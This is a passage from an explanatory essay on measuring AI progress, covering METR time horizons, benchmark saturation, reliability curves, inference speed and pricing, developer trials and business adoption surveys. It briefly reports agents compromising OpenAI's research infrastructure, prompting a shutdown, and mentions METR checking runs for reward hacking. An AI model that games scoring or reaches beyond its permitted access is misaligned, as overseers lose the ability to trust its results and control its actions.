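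One proposed remedy is to measure AI in human working time, which has a true zero and equal units. Lewis objects that this gives strange results as a measure of ability. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 293 minutes and Opus 4.6's was 719, so one new version would count as a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. He thinks the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder, so each doubling of the horizon would be a roughly equal step in ability. Working time also depends on who does the task. On tasks taken from maintaining METR's code, METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the programmers it hired.

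Lewis's objection matters less to an employer, who wants to know which tasks an AI can take over rather than how intelligent it is. A horizon in hours is useful for that, even if an AI with a 12-hour horizon isn't "twice as capable" as one with a six-hour horizon.

Lewis considers money the least bad measure, because what customers will pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them. But a chip shortage can also push prices up, and competition can make excellent work cheap. Revenue is also risky to extrapolate. A reader replying to Lewis noted that on its current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

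### The cost of harder tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which model is better. Around 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so its practical maximum is about 93%. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024.

Replacement tests don't last long either. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a harder successor, appeared in early 2025 with a top score of 13.4%, and Astra has since reached 59.1% without tools. Artificial Analysis removed three saturated tests from its main index and added GDPval-AA, as *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes. By late 2026, the index no longer included GDPval-AA. Its most heavily weighted test of office work is now AA-Briefcase, which simulates projects lasting several weeks and provides thousands of source files.

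GDPval with human graders may be approaching its limit as well. Two graders agreed 71% of the time. If graders make independent mistakes at the same rate, each is right about 82% of the time, so an AI that was better on every task would win only about 82% of comparisons. The real limit is probably higher, since graders should disagree less when one product is much better, and ties add to the headline score. But with the score already at 84.9%, there may be little room left to measure further improvement.

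Longer tasks are expensive to prepare because someone has to time people doing them. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's calculation, timing one person on one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Timing two people on each of 50 such tasks would cost $800,000. METR would also have to find experienced programmers who could spare four weeks.

Grading is also expensive. In GDPval's original design, each model produced three versions of all 220 products, and three experts graded each version. This required 1,980 comparisons for each model, which is about a year of full-time work at more than an hour per comparison. An AI grader is much cheaper, and the one Patwardhan and colleagues built agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between humans. It is harder to tell whether such a grader is reliable when the products are better than anything the human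 experts could have made.

Testing AI on unsolved research problems avoids some of these costs, since nobody has to write an answer key and a solution is valuable in itself. But each problem is a fair test only once, because later models may have seen the solution in training.

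## Independence: how much work AI finishes without help

An agent can produce excellent work and still save nobody any time, if a person has to correct it every ten minutes. Independence is how much an AI gets done without that help. People often call this "autonomy", a word that can mean:

- the length of task an AI finishes alone
- how rarely a person has to step in
- whether the AI may act without asking for approval.

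An AI can do well on one of these and badly on another. A driverless car might complete a long trip but need a remote assistant twice on the way and have no permit to operate in the next city.

What AI agents are permitted to do can change overnight while their ability stays the same. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The shutdown presumably did not change what the agents were capable of, and some training later resumed under tighter security.

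How often people step in is hard to measure. Someone intervened at least once on most of the successful OpenAI tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, but that could mean one quick hint or 20 corrections per task. Even when no one is intervening, the agents don't choose what to work on. OpenAI describes its automated "research intern" as working under human direction, with people setting priorities and judging results.

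Only the length of task has a widely used measure, METR's time horizon.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR then times skilled people doing the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and a task typically gets about four attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.

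Agents attempt the same tasks six times each, without help. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the work as intended.

For each agent, METR then fits an S-shaped logistic curve:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the number of minutes the task takes a human, α reflects the agent's ability and β is how sharply success falls each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At 80% the left side is about 1.39. An agent with an α of 4.2 and a β of 0.6 would have a 50% horizon of 128 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 26.

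METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. But doing many short tasks in a row doesn't lengthen their time horizons, because a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. The steps of a long task depend on one another, as when someone debugs a complex system and each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

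### From 50 minutes to the limits of the test

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025 and put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes. A later version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

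By the end of 2025, METR was running out of hard tasks to test AI on. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 had been timed with people completing them, so METR used estimates of how long the rest would take.

The first five rows below come from that release. The last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), written after she joined METR.

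| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

(METR corrected a fitting error in March, which is probably why later sources give Opus 4.5 a little under five hours.)

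In January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 came out and reached about 12 hours. She doesn't take that figure literally, because the model could do nearly everything in the test. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al.), on 20 November 2026. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months.

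The speed-up depends partly on the starting date and the choice of tasks. With the January tasks, the horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Changing the tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and cut the estimate for an older GPT-4 by 57%, which made the same history look steeper. METR acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks. Still, the doubling time since 2023 is well below seven months on either set.

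### Where models still trail people

Developers can train a model on coding by checking its answers automatically, so a test made of coding tasks may overstate its abilities. The November update therefore included work that depends on judgement and matters for automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, gives two examples. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

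AI models are improving at test design. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". None of the designs was useful, so the bar must be lower than usefulness. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish, so nobody can yet say whether judgement is a few doublings behind coding or improving more slowly.

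The time horizon is also a flawed measure of independence because it combines independence with quality. In these tasks, one agent may work for hours without help but design a useless test, while another writes good code but gets stuck on a missing password. METR scores both as failures, even though only the second agent needed help.

A stricter scorer would therefore shorten every horizon without any agent needing more help. METR has found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. One could separate quality from independence by fixing a standard of quality and counting the hints an agent needs to meet it. An agent that needs one ten-second hint to finish a day's work is nearly independent, but METR's results don't distinguish it from an agent that can't do the work at all.

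### What the horizon implies about reliability

Most employers want work to succeed far more than half the time. Ord proposed a simple way to calculate how short a task has to be for that in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose that an agent has the same chance of ruining a task in each minute's worth of human work. Its chance of getting through without a fatal mistake then shrinks steadily, like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample. If h is the 50% horizon, its chance of success on a task of length t is

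0.5^(t/h)

An agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks.

The 80% horizon is the task length t at which 0.5^(t/h) = 0.8. Taking logarithms gives t = h × ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or about 0.32h. The same steps give about 0.0145h for 99%. An agent with a two-hour 50% horizon is therefore 80% reliable on tasks of up to 39 minutes, and 99% reliable only on tasks under two minutes.

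Kwa and colleagues found that measured 80% horizons are roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon, less than the third that Ord's model predicts. GPT-5's original results, quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The table compares Ord's model with a logistic curve drawn through those two points.

| GPT-5 | Ord's model | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
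| 99% horizon | 2 minutes | 29 seconds |
| 90% horizon | 21 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 50% horizon | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| Chance of success on a nine-hour task | 7% | 25% |

The logistic curve gives GPT-5 a lower success rate on short tasks than Ord's model does, and a much higher one on long tasks. This is probably because tasks of the same length aren't equally hard for an AI. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each task, six attempts at a task would all have the same result for only about one task in 32.

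If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the tasks with mixed results, about two-thirds of its failures were on tasks it never got right, where retrying would have cost more money without helping.

Ord's formula could still be roughly right for tasks of one kind, which vary less in difficulty. The logistic curve doesn't explain how agents fail either. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematics puzzles, treats it only as a convenient summary.

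The two curves disagree most at 99%, where there is the least evidence. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. (If 1% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would only just reach 99%.)

On either curve, though, agents are 99% reliable only on tasks much shorter than their 50% horizon. To be 99% reliable on eight-hour tasks, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 550 hours in Ord's model and about 2,200 hours on the logistic curve. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months and the curve kept its shape, agents would reach 99% reliability at any given task length about 22 to 29 months after reaching 50%.

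Redwood Research's forecast for easily checked software tasks implies an even bigger gap between the time horizons at 50% and 90% reliability. It puts the 90% horizon at hours or days, whereas in Ord's model a one-year horizon at 50% would correspond to nearly two months at 90%.

### How far to trust the hours

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve and estimated each task's difficulty based on which systems had solved it. Difficulty hardly changed across tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, but rose roughly as METR assumes outside that range.

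An improvement from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold and look identical on METR's chart. The new curves also better predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting. The chart probably exaggerates how much models improved while their horizons were in the flat stretch, but the best models passed it some time ago. A more serious problem for forecasts is that nobody knows whether tasks longer than those METR has tried include another flat stretch, or a steep one.

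Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also found that their estimates of each system's general ability, once rescaled, almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore track progress on software tasks well, even where the hours it gives are inaccurate.

Uncertainty about the human times affects METR's time horizons much more than their doubling time. METR's original analysis treats each task's time as exact, though for 29% of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 set, METR used an expert's value instead of successful timed attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. If METR's times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would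 raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error shifts the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months. The interval for Opus 4.6 is a bigger problem because its upper end is about 12 times its lower end, a gap equal to 13 months of progress. ErnestScribbler also notes that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which can't be ruled out from the public data. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the doubling time itself could be wrong.

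These corrections would not make METR's tasks more like ordinary work. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite test of success, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and it expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

In some fields, the time a task takes a human may not be the right scale for measuring what AI can do. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier research, including METR's own, in which that time poorly predicted whether an AI could answer questions about videos or do a broad range of paid tasks. An employer in those fields couldn't use a time horizon measured in hours to decide which tasks to give to AI.

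### Tasks from real researchers

OpenAI has published a more realistic test, based on tasks its own researchers gave to agents. Among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimates that agents completed 46% without any help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs finished models for users.

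An overall rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks researchers give agents. If they gave equal numbers of monitoring and inference-code tasks, the average would be 52%. With four monitoring tasks for every inference-code task, the same agents would average 68%.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses these results and similar ones from Google to argue that benchmarks badly overstate how long AI can work alone. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons for the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The best model available on 1 September has a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

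Naam inferred the long horizons in this comparison from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from METR measurements, and 26.7 hours is well above the 16 hours at which METR's tests had stopped being reliable. The ratio of 133 mostly compares company data with an extrapolation.

METR and OpenAI may also base their task lengths on different kinds of people. METR times people who are new to a project, whom it likens to new hires and freelancers. OpenAI's task lengths may instead reflect how long its own researchers would take. If so, and if the two groups differ as much as METR's engineers and the programmers it hired, who differed tenfold, Naam's 33-fold gap could shrink to about threefold. That would be an extreme case, because the tenfold figure comes from work on METR's own code and many research tasks are new to everyone.

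Some tasks are impossible for any agent, perhaps because the researcher forgot to attach a file or the idea was never going to work. METR removes such tasks from its tests when it finds them, but a company's records will contain some. If they make up 15% of the total, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the rest to succeed on 80% overall. If its success on the rest follows METR's usual curve, its 80% horizon falls to a fifth of its length, while its 50% horizon falls by only a third. If 20% of tasks were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon.

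Something like this seems to be happening in OpenAI's figures. Its agents succeed at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, so their 50% horizon is probably between two and three hours. Their 80% horizon is 12 minutes, about a twelfth of that, while METR usually finds a fifth. But the same pattern could arise because agents are good at some kinds of work, such as monitoring, and bad at others.

Critics have raised the impossible-tasks objection with Naam. They have also suggested that the Epoch index is a poor basis for estimating horizons, and that Anthropic, whose internal results are mostly secret, may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. METR had already warned that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do eight hours of a professional's daily work.

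Naam is right about the practical conclusion. Even on the most generous reading, agents at OpenAI fail more than half the time on tasks that would take a person an afternoon, so a manager who planned around a benchmark horizon of several days would expect far too much of them. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from its staff than on METR's original tasks. The exact size of the gap is much less certain than the figure of "33 times" implies.

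His claim that the gap is growing is weaker. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. But success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. On a curve with METR's usual slope, that increase implies a horizon that doubles about every four months, close to METR's 3.6. In Ord's model, it implies doubling every seven or eight months. Progress can be slow at 80% and fast at 50% if better models solve more of the hard tasks but a minority remains out of reach.

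Outside AI companies, agents have had much less freedom. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build or run agents and studied 20 cases in detail. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

A step might be one search or one edit, so a long coding task needs far more than ten. But the survey is a year old, and builders often chose the limit because they preferred simple designs they could control. Their biggest difficulty was making sure that an agent's work was correct. A longer time horizon doesn't remove that difficulty, because someone still has to find the tasks the agent failed.

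## Speed: how long AI takes to deliver a finished result

The time someone spends finding an agent's failures is part of how long the work takes, though most claims about AI's speed leave it out. People who call an AI fast may mean any of four things:

- it generates many tokens per second
- one agent finishes a task quickly
- the customer soon has a result they can accept, after any retries and checking
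- it learns a new kind of work quickly.

Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens a second, or about 40 words, which is far faster than anyone types. Yet OpenAI reports that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, the computer-use test. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored lower. An agent can also finish sooner by generating fewer tokens, which probably explains some of Astra's gain, since OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* reports that it beat earlier models on several tests with substantially fewer tokens.

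Whether AI is faster than people depends on the task. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) says GPT-5 was much faster than people at reading, writing and mathematics, but slower at some tasks that involved images, sound or using a computer. GPT-5 sometimes reasoned at length about things that needed hardly any thought.

A time horizon is based on how long tasks take a person, so it measures none of these four things. An agent with a one-day horizon might finish a day-long task in an hour, or it might take three days.

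### Why faster tokens cost more

To generate each token, an ordinary AI chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which limits its speed more than the arithmetic does. One fetch can serve a group of customers, so larger groups make tokens cheaper. But each extra customer adds some work, so everyone waits a little longer for the next token.

Imagine a rack of chips that needs 5 milliseconds to fetch the parameters and another 0.1 milliseconds for each customer.

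| Customers served together | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total | Cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 8,000 | 1× |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 1.6× |
| 10 | 167 | 1,667 | 4.8× |
| 1 | 196 | 196 | 41× |

Cutting the group from 200 customers to 50 makes tokens arrive 2.5 times as fast for 1.6 times the cost. But a customer with the whole rack to themselves gets only about five times the original speed, at 41 times the cost.

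Anthropic and OpenAI both sell faster service at higher prices. Anthropic's *Fast mode* explains that customers get the same model with the same abilities, but served differently so that tokens arrive up to 2.5 times as fast. The first token doesn't necessarily arrive sooner. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* includes a 99% guarantee of more than 80 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also sells an even faster tier, Ultrafast.

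| Service | Speed compared with standard | Price compared with standard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode at launch | Up to 2.5× | Up to 6× |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | Up to 2.5× | 2× |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | Up to 8× | 6× |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, in the background | Done within 2 hours | 0.7× |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, in the background | Done within 8 hours | 0.6× |

The first row comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*, the second from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the remaining prices from OpenAI's *Flagship models*. Ultrafast costs only three times the standard rate for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, but that will double in March 2027. A million output tokens from that model will then cost $24 for a customer who can wait eight hours and $240 for one who uses Ultrafast.

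The price of faster output has fallen quickly. Anthropic charged $150 per million output tokens for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 in fast mode, then $50 for Opus 4.8. It charges $40 for Opus 5.5.

Specialised chips offer a way around the memory problem. Cerebras makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, each with 44 gigabytes of memory on the chip itself, so the model's parameters don't have to be fetched from separate memory. Kimi K2.6 would need at least a dozen of these chips. VentureBeat (2026) reported that Kimi ran at 981 tokens a second on Cerebras chips, 6.7 times as fast as on the fastest cloud service using ordinary graphics chips. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), Cerebras chips ran GPT-5.6 Sol in August at up to 750 tokens a second, or 14 times its standard speed.

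Ordinary chips have since narrowed the gap. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) describes how Astra's Ultrafast mode, which is up to eight times as fast, runs on Nvidia's graphics chips. OpenAI also used its own models to improve the software that serves it. Harris works for Nvidia, and the eightfold figure is a maximum, so customers may see a smaller speedup.

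Whether the extra speed is worth buying depends mostly on what the person does while waiting. Suppose an agent generates 100,000 tokens for a task. Excluding input, this takes 31 minutes and costs $5 at Astra's standard speed and price, or about four minutes and $30 with Ultrafast at full speed. The extra $25 saves 27 minutes, which is worth $54 if an engineer paid $120 an hour would otherwise sit idle, but very little if the engineer has other work to do.

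### The part of the job that doesn't get faster

Generating tokens faster speeds up only the part of a job that consists of generating tokens. To see how much this matters, suppose a job takes one unit of time and AI does a share f of it s times as fast. That share now takes f/s, while the rest still takes 1 − f. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the overall speed-up:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

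Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI does six hours of a ten-hour job 30 times as fast, those six hours shrink to 12 minutes, but the other four hours don't change. The whole job then takes 4 hours 12 minutes, so it is only about 2.4 times as fast. The same limit applies to a company that automates the coding in AI research but not the rest.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | That share is 5 times as fast | 30 times as fast | Instant |
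|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.9× | 2.4× | 2.5× |
| 90% | 3.6× | 7.7× | 10× |
| 99% | 4.8× | 23× | 100× |

Cerebras has published a real example. In Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026), the company ran the office tasks from GDPval on the standard and Ultrafast versions of the model. Although tokens can come 14 times as fast on Ultrafast, the tasks finished only 5.6 times as fast. By the formula, that is what happens if generating tokens took up about 88% of the original time. The remaining 12% presumably went on things like opening files and running programs. If so, even instant tokens would make the tasks only about nine times as fast. (The 88% is rough, because 14 is the maximum and the tokens in this test may have come more slowly.)

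Agents can shrink that remainder by working during waits. For example, GPT-6 can keep reasoning or use a second tool while the first one runs.

The 5.6-fold figure doesn't include the time a person spends checking the result. Suppose an agent takes 10 minutes per attempt, an engineer takes 15 minutes to check each result, and half the attempts succeed. An accepted result then takes 50 minutes on average. Making the agent eight times as fast cuts this to about 33 minutes, while raising its success rate to 80% at the original speed cuts it to about 31. A buyer who needs results quickly may therefore gain more from a more reliable model than from a faster one.

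Small gains in speed sometimes save a lot of elapsed time, because a result that is ready at eight in the evening usually goes unread until the next morning. OpenAI's researchers commonly ran a batch of experiments overnight and looked at the results the next day. With Ultrafast, some now complete several rounds in one workday.

### When more copies help

A company can also speed up a job by dividing it among many copies of an AI. For example, in September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026).

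If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they put in 880,000 hours. One agent running day and night would need a century to do as much. A single well-directed agent would probably need less time, because some of the 10,000 must have followed dead ends or repeated one another's work. But the job can't have contained a chain of steps, each depending on the one before, that took longer than 88 hours.

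Few jobs divide so well. The formula for overall speed-up applies here too, with f as the share of the work that agents can divide and s as the number of agents. For 10,000 agents to work even 5,000 times as fast as one, they must be able to divide all but 0.01% of the job. Mathematics is well suited to this because agents can explore many approaches at once and a computer can check a formal proof without waiting for a person. By contrast, a clinical trial that follows patients for a year takes at least that long, however many agents work on it.

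The 88 hours may also leave out some human work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished research with Levent Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, people had already done a difficult part of the work before the 88 hours began.

On everyday work, models increasingly split up tasks themselves. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can work for days on loosely defined engineering problems and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are agents it assigns to parts of its task. OpenAI also trained Astra to delegate to subagents, but warns developers that it may do so less often than they'd like.

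### Trials with software developers

METR tried to measure the effect of AI on elapsed time directly, in a randomised trial from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

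That result, which people still quote, describes the tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out AI having no effect.

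METR doesn't trust these numbers and thinks the true saving was probably larger. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. The trial therefore missed the tasks on which AI saved the most time.

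Even timing the work became difficult because many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, as METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes. A developer working alone might need two hours for each of three tasks. With three agents running side by side, each task might take three hours because the developer keeps switching between them, but all three would be done in three hours instead of six.

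Counting finished work avoids that problem. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put this figure into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. The models assume that the code is as good per line as before and no wordier, which is a strong assumption for code written by AI. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

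AI very probably saves experienced developers time now, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. All of this later evidence is less reliable than the first trial. However, the second trial's flaws mostly hid AI's benefits, and developers who hate working without AI are unlikely to be wrong that it speeds them up, even if they exaggerate by how much.

### How quickly AI learns new work

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 40% chance that by 2043 someone would invent a way for AGI to learn faster than people do, assuming the basic algorithms already existed. People take years or decades to learn many skills, and they learn from feedback that comes one step at a time. A restaurant manager changes the menu, watches the takings for a few months, and then tries something else. An AI that had to learn this way would also have to wait months for each result, however fast its chips. Allyn-Feuer and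 Sanders thought it would need new ways to simulate the work or practise in parallel.

In *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab*, Newman wasn't sure whether AI would train faster than human experts. He pointed out that OpenAI seemed to have trained GPT-4 in about a year, whereas experts in some fields need decades. But he thought training might slow to a human pace as AI moved on to deeper skills.

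That hasn't happened for some deep skills. In mathematics and coding, automatic marking allows the parallel practice that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said was missing. Progress has also been quick on tests of other work. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, followed by Fable 5.1 and then, in November, Fable 5.2. From 5.1 to 5.2, scores rose from 17.9% to 41.3% on freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index and from 27.6% to 64.9% on a simulated robotics test. Some of the training may have started before June, and doubling a test score isn't the same as learning a trade. Still, few people improve that much at two such different tasks in under five months, and every copy of the new model has the improvement from its first day.

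Models are much worse at learning on the job. Khoja and Hiscott explain that a model's parameters are frozen once training ends, so it can't retain what it learns from its work, which is why GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. A model can keep a long record of a project in its context while working on it, but they thought this impractical over weeks or months. In October 2025, they expected a solution to need one breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 have since shown that a model can work out an unfamiliar environment in fewer steps than most people, at least within a single session.

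With 17 years still to go, 40% looks too low. AI already learns faster than people where a computer can grade or simulate the work. The remaining doubt is about skills like the restaurant manager's. Ten thousand copies could each run a restaurant and pool what they learned, gaining more experience in a season than any person gets in a lifetime, but they would still have to wait for the season to end.

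## Adoption: legal permission, purchase and actual use

Even an AI that is cheap, plentiful, skilled, independent and fast does no work until someone may use it and decides to. Ideally, a measure of adoption would give the share of work that AI actually does, but few surveys attempt that. Most count the businesses or people who have reached one of five stages:

- the law allows AI to do the work
- an organisation pays for it
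- some of the staff use it
- staff use it for much of their work
- the organisation changes its jobs and procedures to suit it.

Office work such as drafting an advertisement needs no licence, so the law rarely stops an office from using AI. Driverless taxis, by contrast, need permits, and in licensed professions permission can depend on the task. Illinois has barred AI from providing therapy since August 2025, but therapists there may use it for paperwork. American lawyers can draft with AI but are responsible for what they file, and judges have fined some whose briefs cited cases that AI had made up.

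Organisations don't always pass through these stages in order, because staff often use free tools before their employer has bought anything. Britain's official statistics agency, the ONS, found in mid-2026 that 55% of working people used AI for work or education. Only 35% of businesses with at least ten employees reported using it.

### How one population gets several adoption rates

The share of those British businesses using AI has almost tripled, from about 12% in late 2023 to 35%. But only 10% of the businesses using AI say they use it extensively, which is 3.5% of all businesses with at least ten employees. One could accurately report British adoption as 55%, 35% or 3.5%, depending on the measure.

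Company size matters much less at the later stage. The ONS found that 49% of businesses with 250 or more employees use AI, compared with 28% of those with fewer than ten. Among users, though, 9% of the large businesses and 17% of the small ones use it extensively. Multiplying the two rates gives between 4% and 5% of all businesses in both groups. (Large businesses were also more often unsure how much they used AI, so their true figure may be higher.)

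American surveys disagree even more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three from the end of 2025. In the Census Bureau's survey, about 18% of firms used AI. In another, about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. The third, a survey of senior business leaders, gave about 78%. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) explains that the Census Bureau counts every firm equally, while the survey of leaders weights firms by headcount.

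In a hypothetical economy of ten firms, nine have ten employees each and don't use AI. The tenth has 910 employees, 200 of whom use it. Counting firms gives an adoption rate of 10%, counting workers gives 20%, and weighting firms by headcount gives 91%.

The Census Bureau has changed its question about AI use twice. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. It then asked about "any of its business functions", and the figure rose to about 18% (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). A year later an executive order renamed AI, so since 19 October 2026 the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (IBTimes UK 2026) reports that 13.9% of businesses are now unsure whether they use AI. That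 share has risen, but nobody has shown that the new name caused the increase.

Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives a figure of 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October, the last from before the renaming. Among firms with at least 250 employees, Willison puts the average over the six latest surveys at 40.7%.

Adoption looks higher when measured by payments. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) reports that 55.9% of US businesses in the Ramp AI Index paid for an AI product or service in September. The index covers only Ramp's customers, although FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes it as covering "all businesses". Ramp's customers are probably keener on new technology than the average firm, which would explain why more than twice as many businesses appear to pay for AI as to use it. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite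 steady improvement* (2025) gives Eurostat's figures for the European Union.

| Stage | Figure | What it counts |
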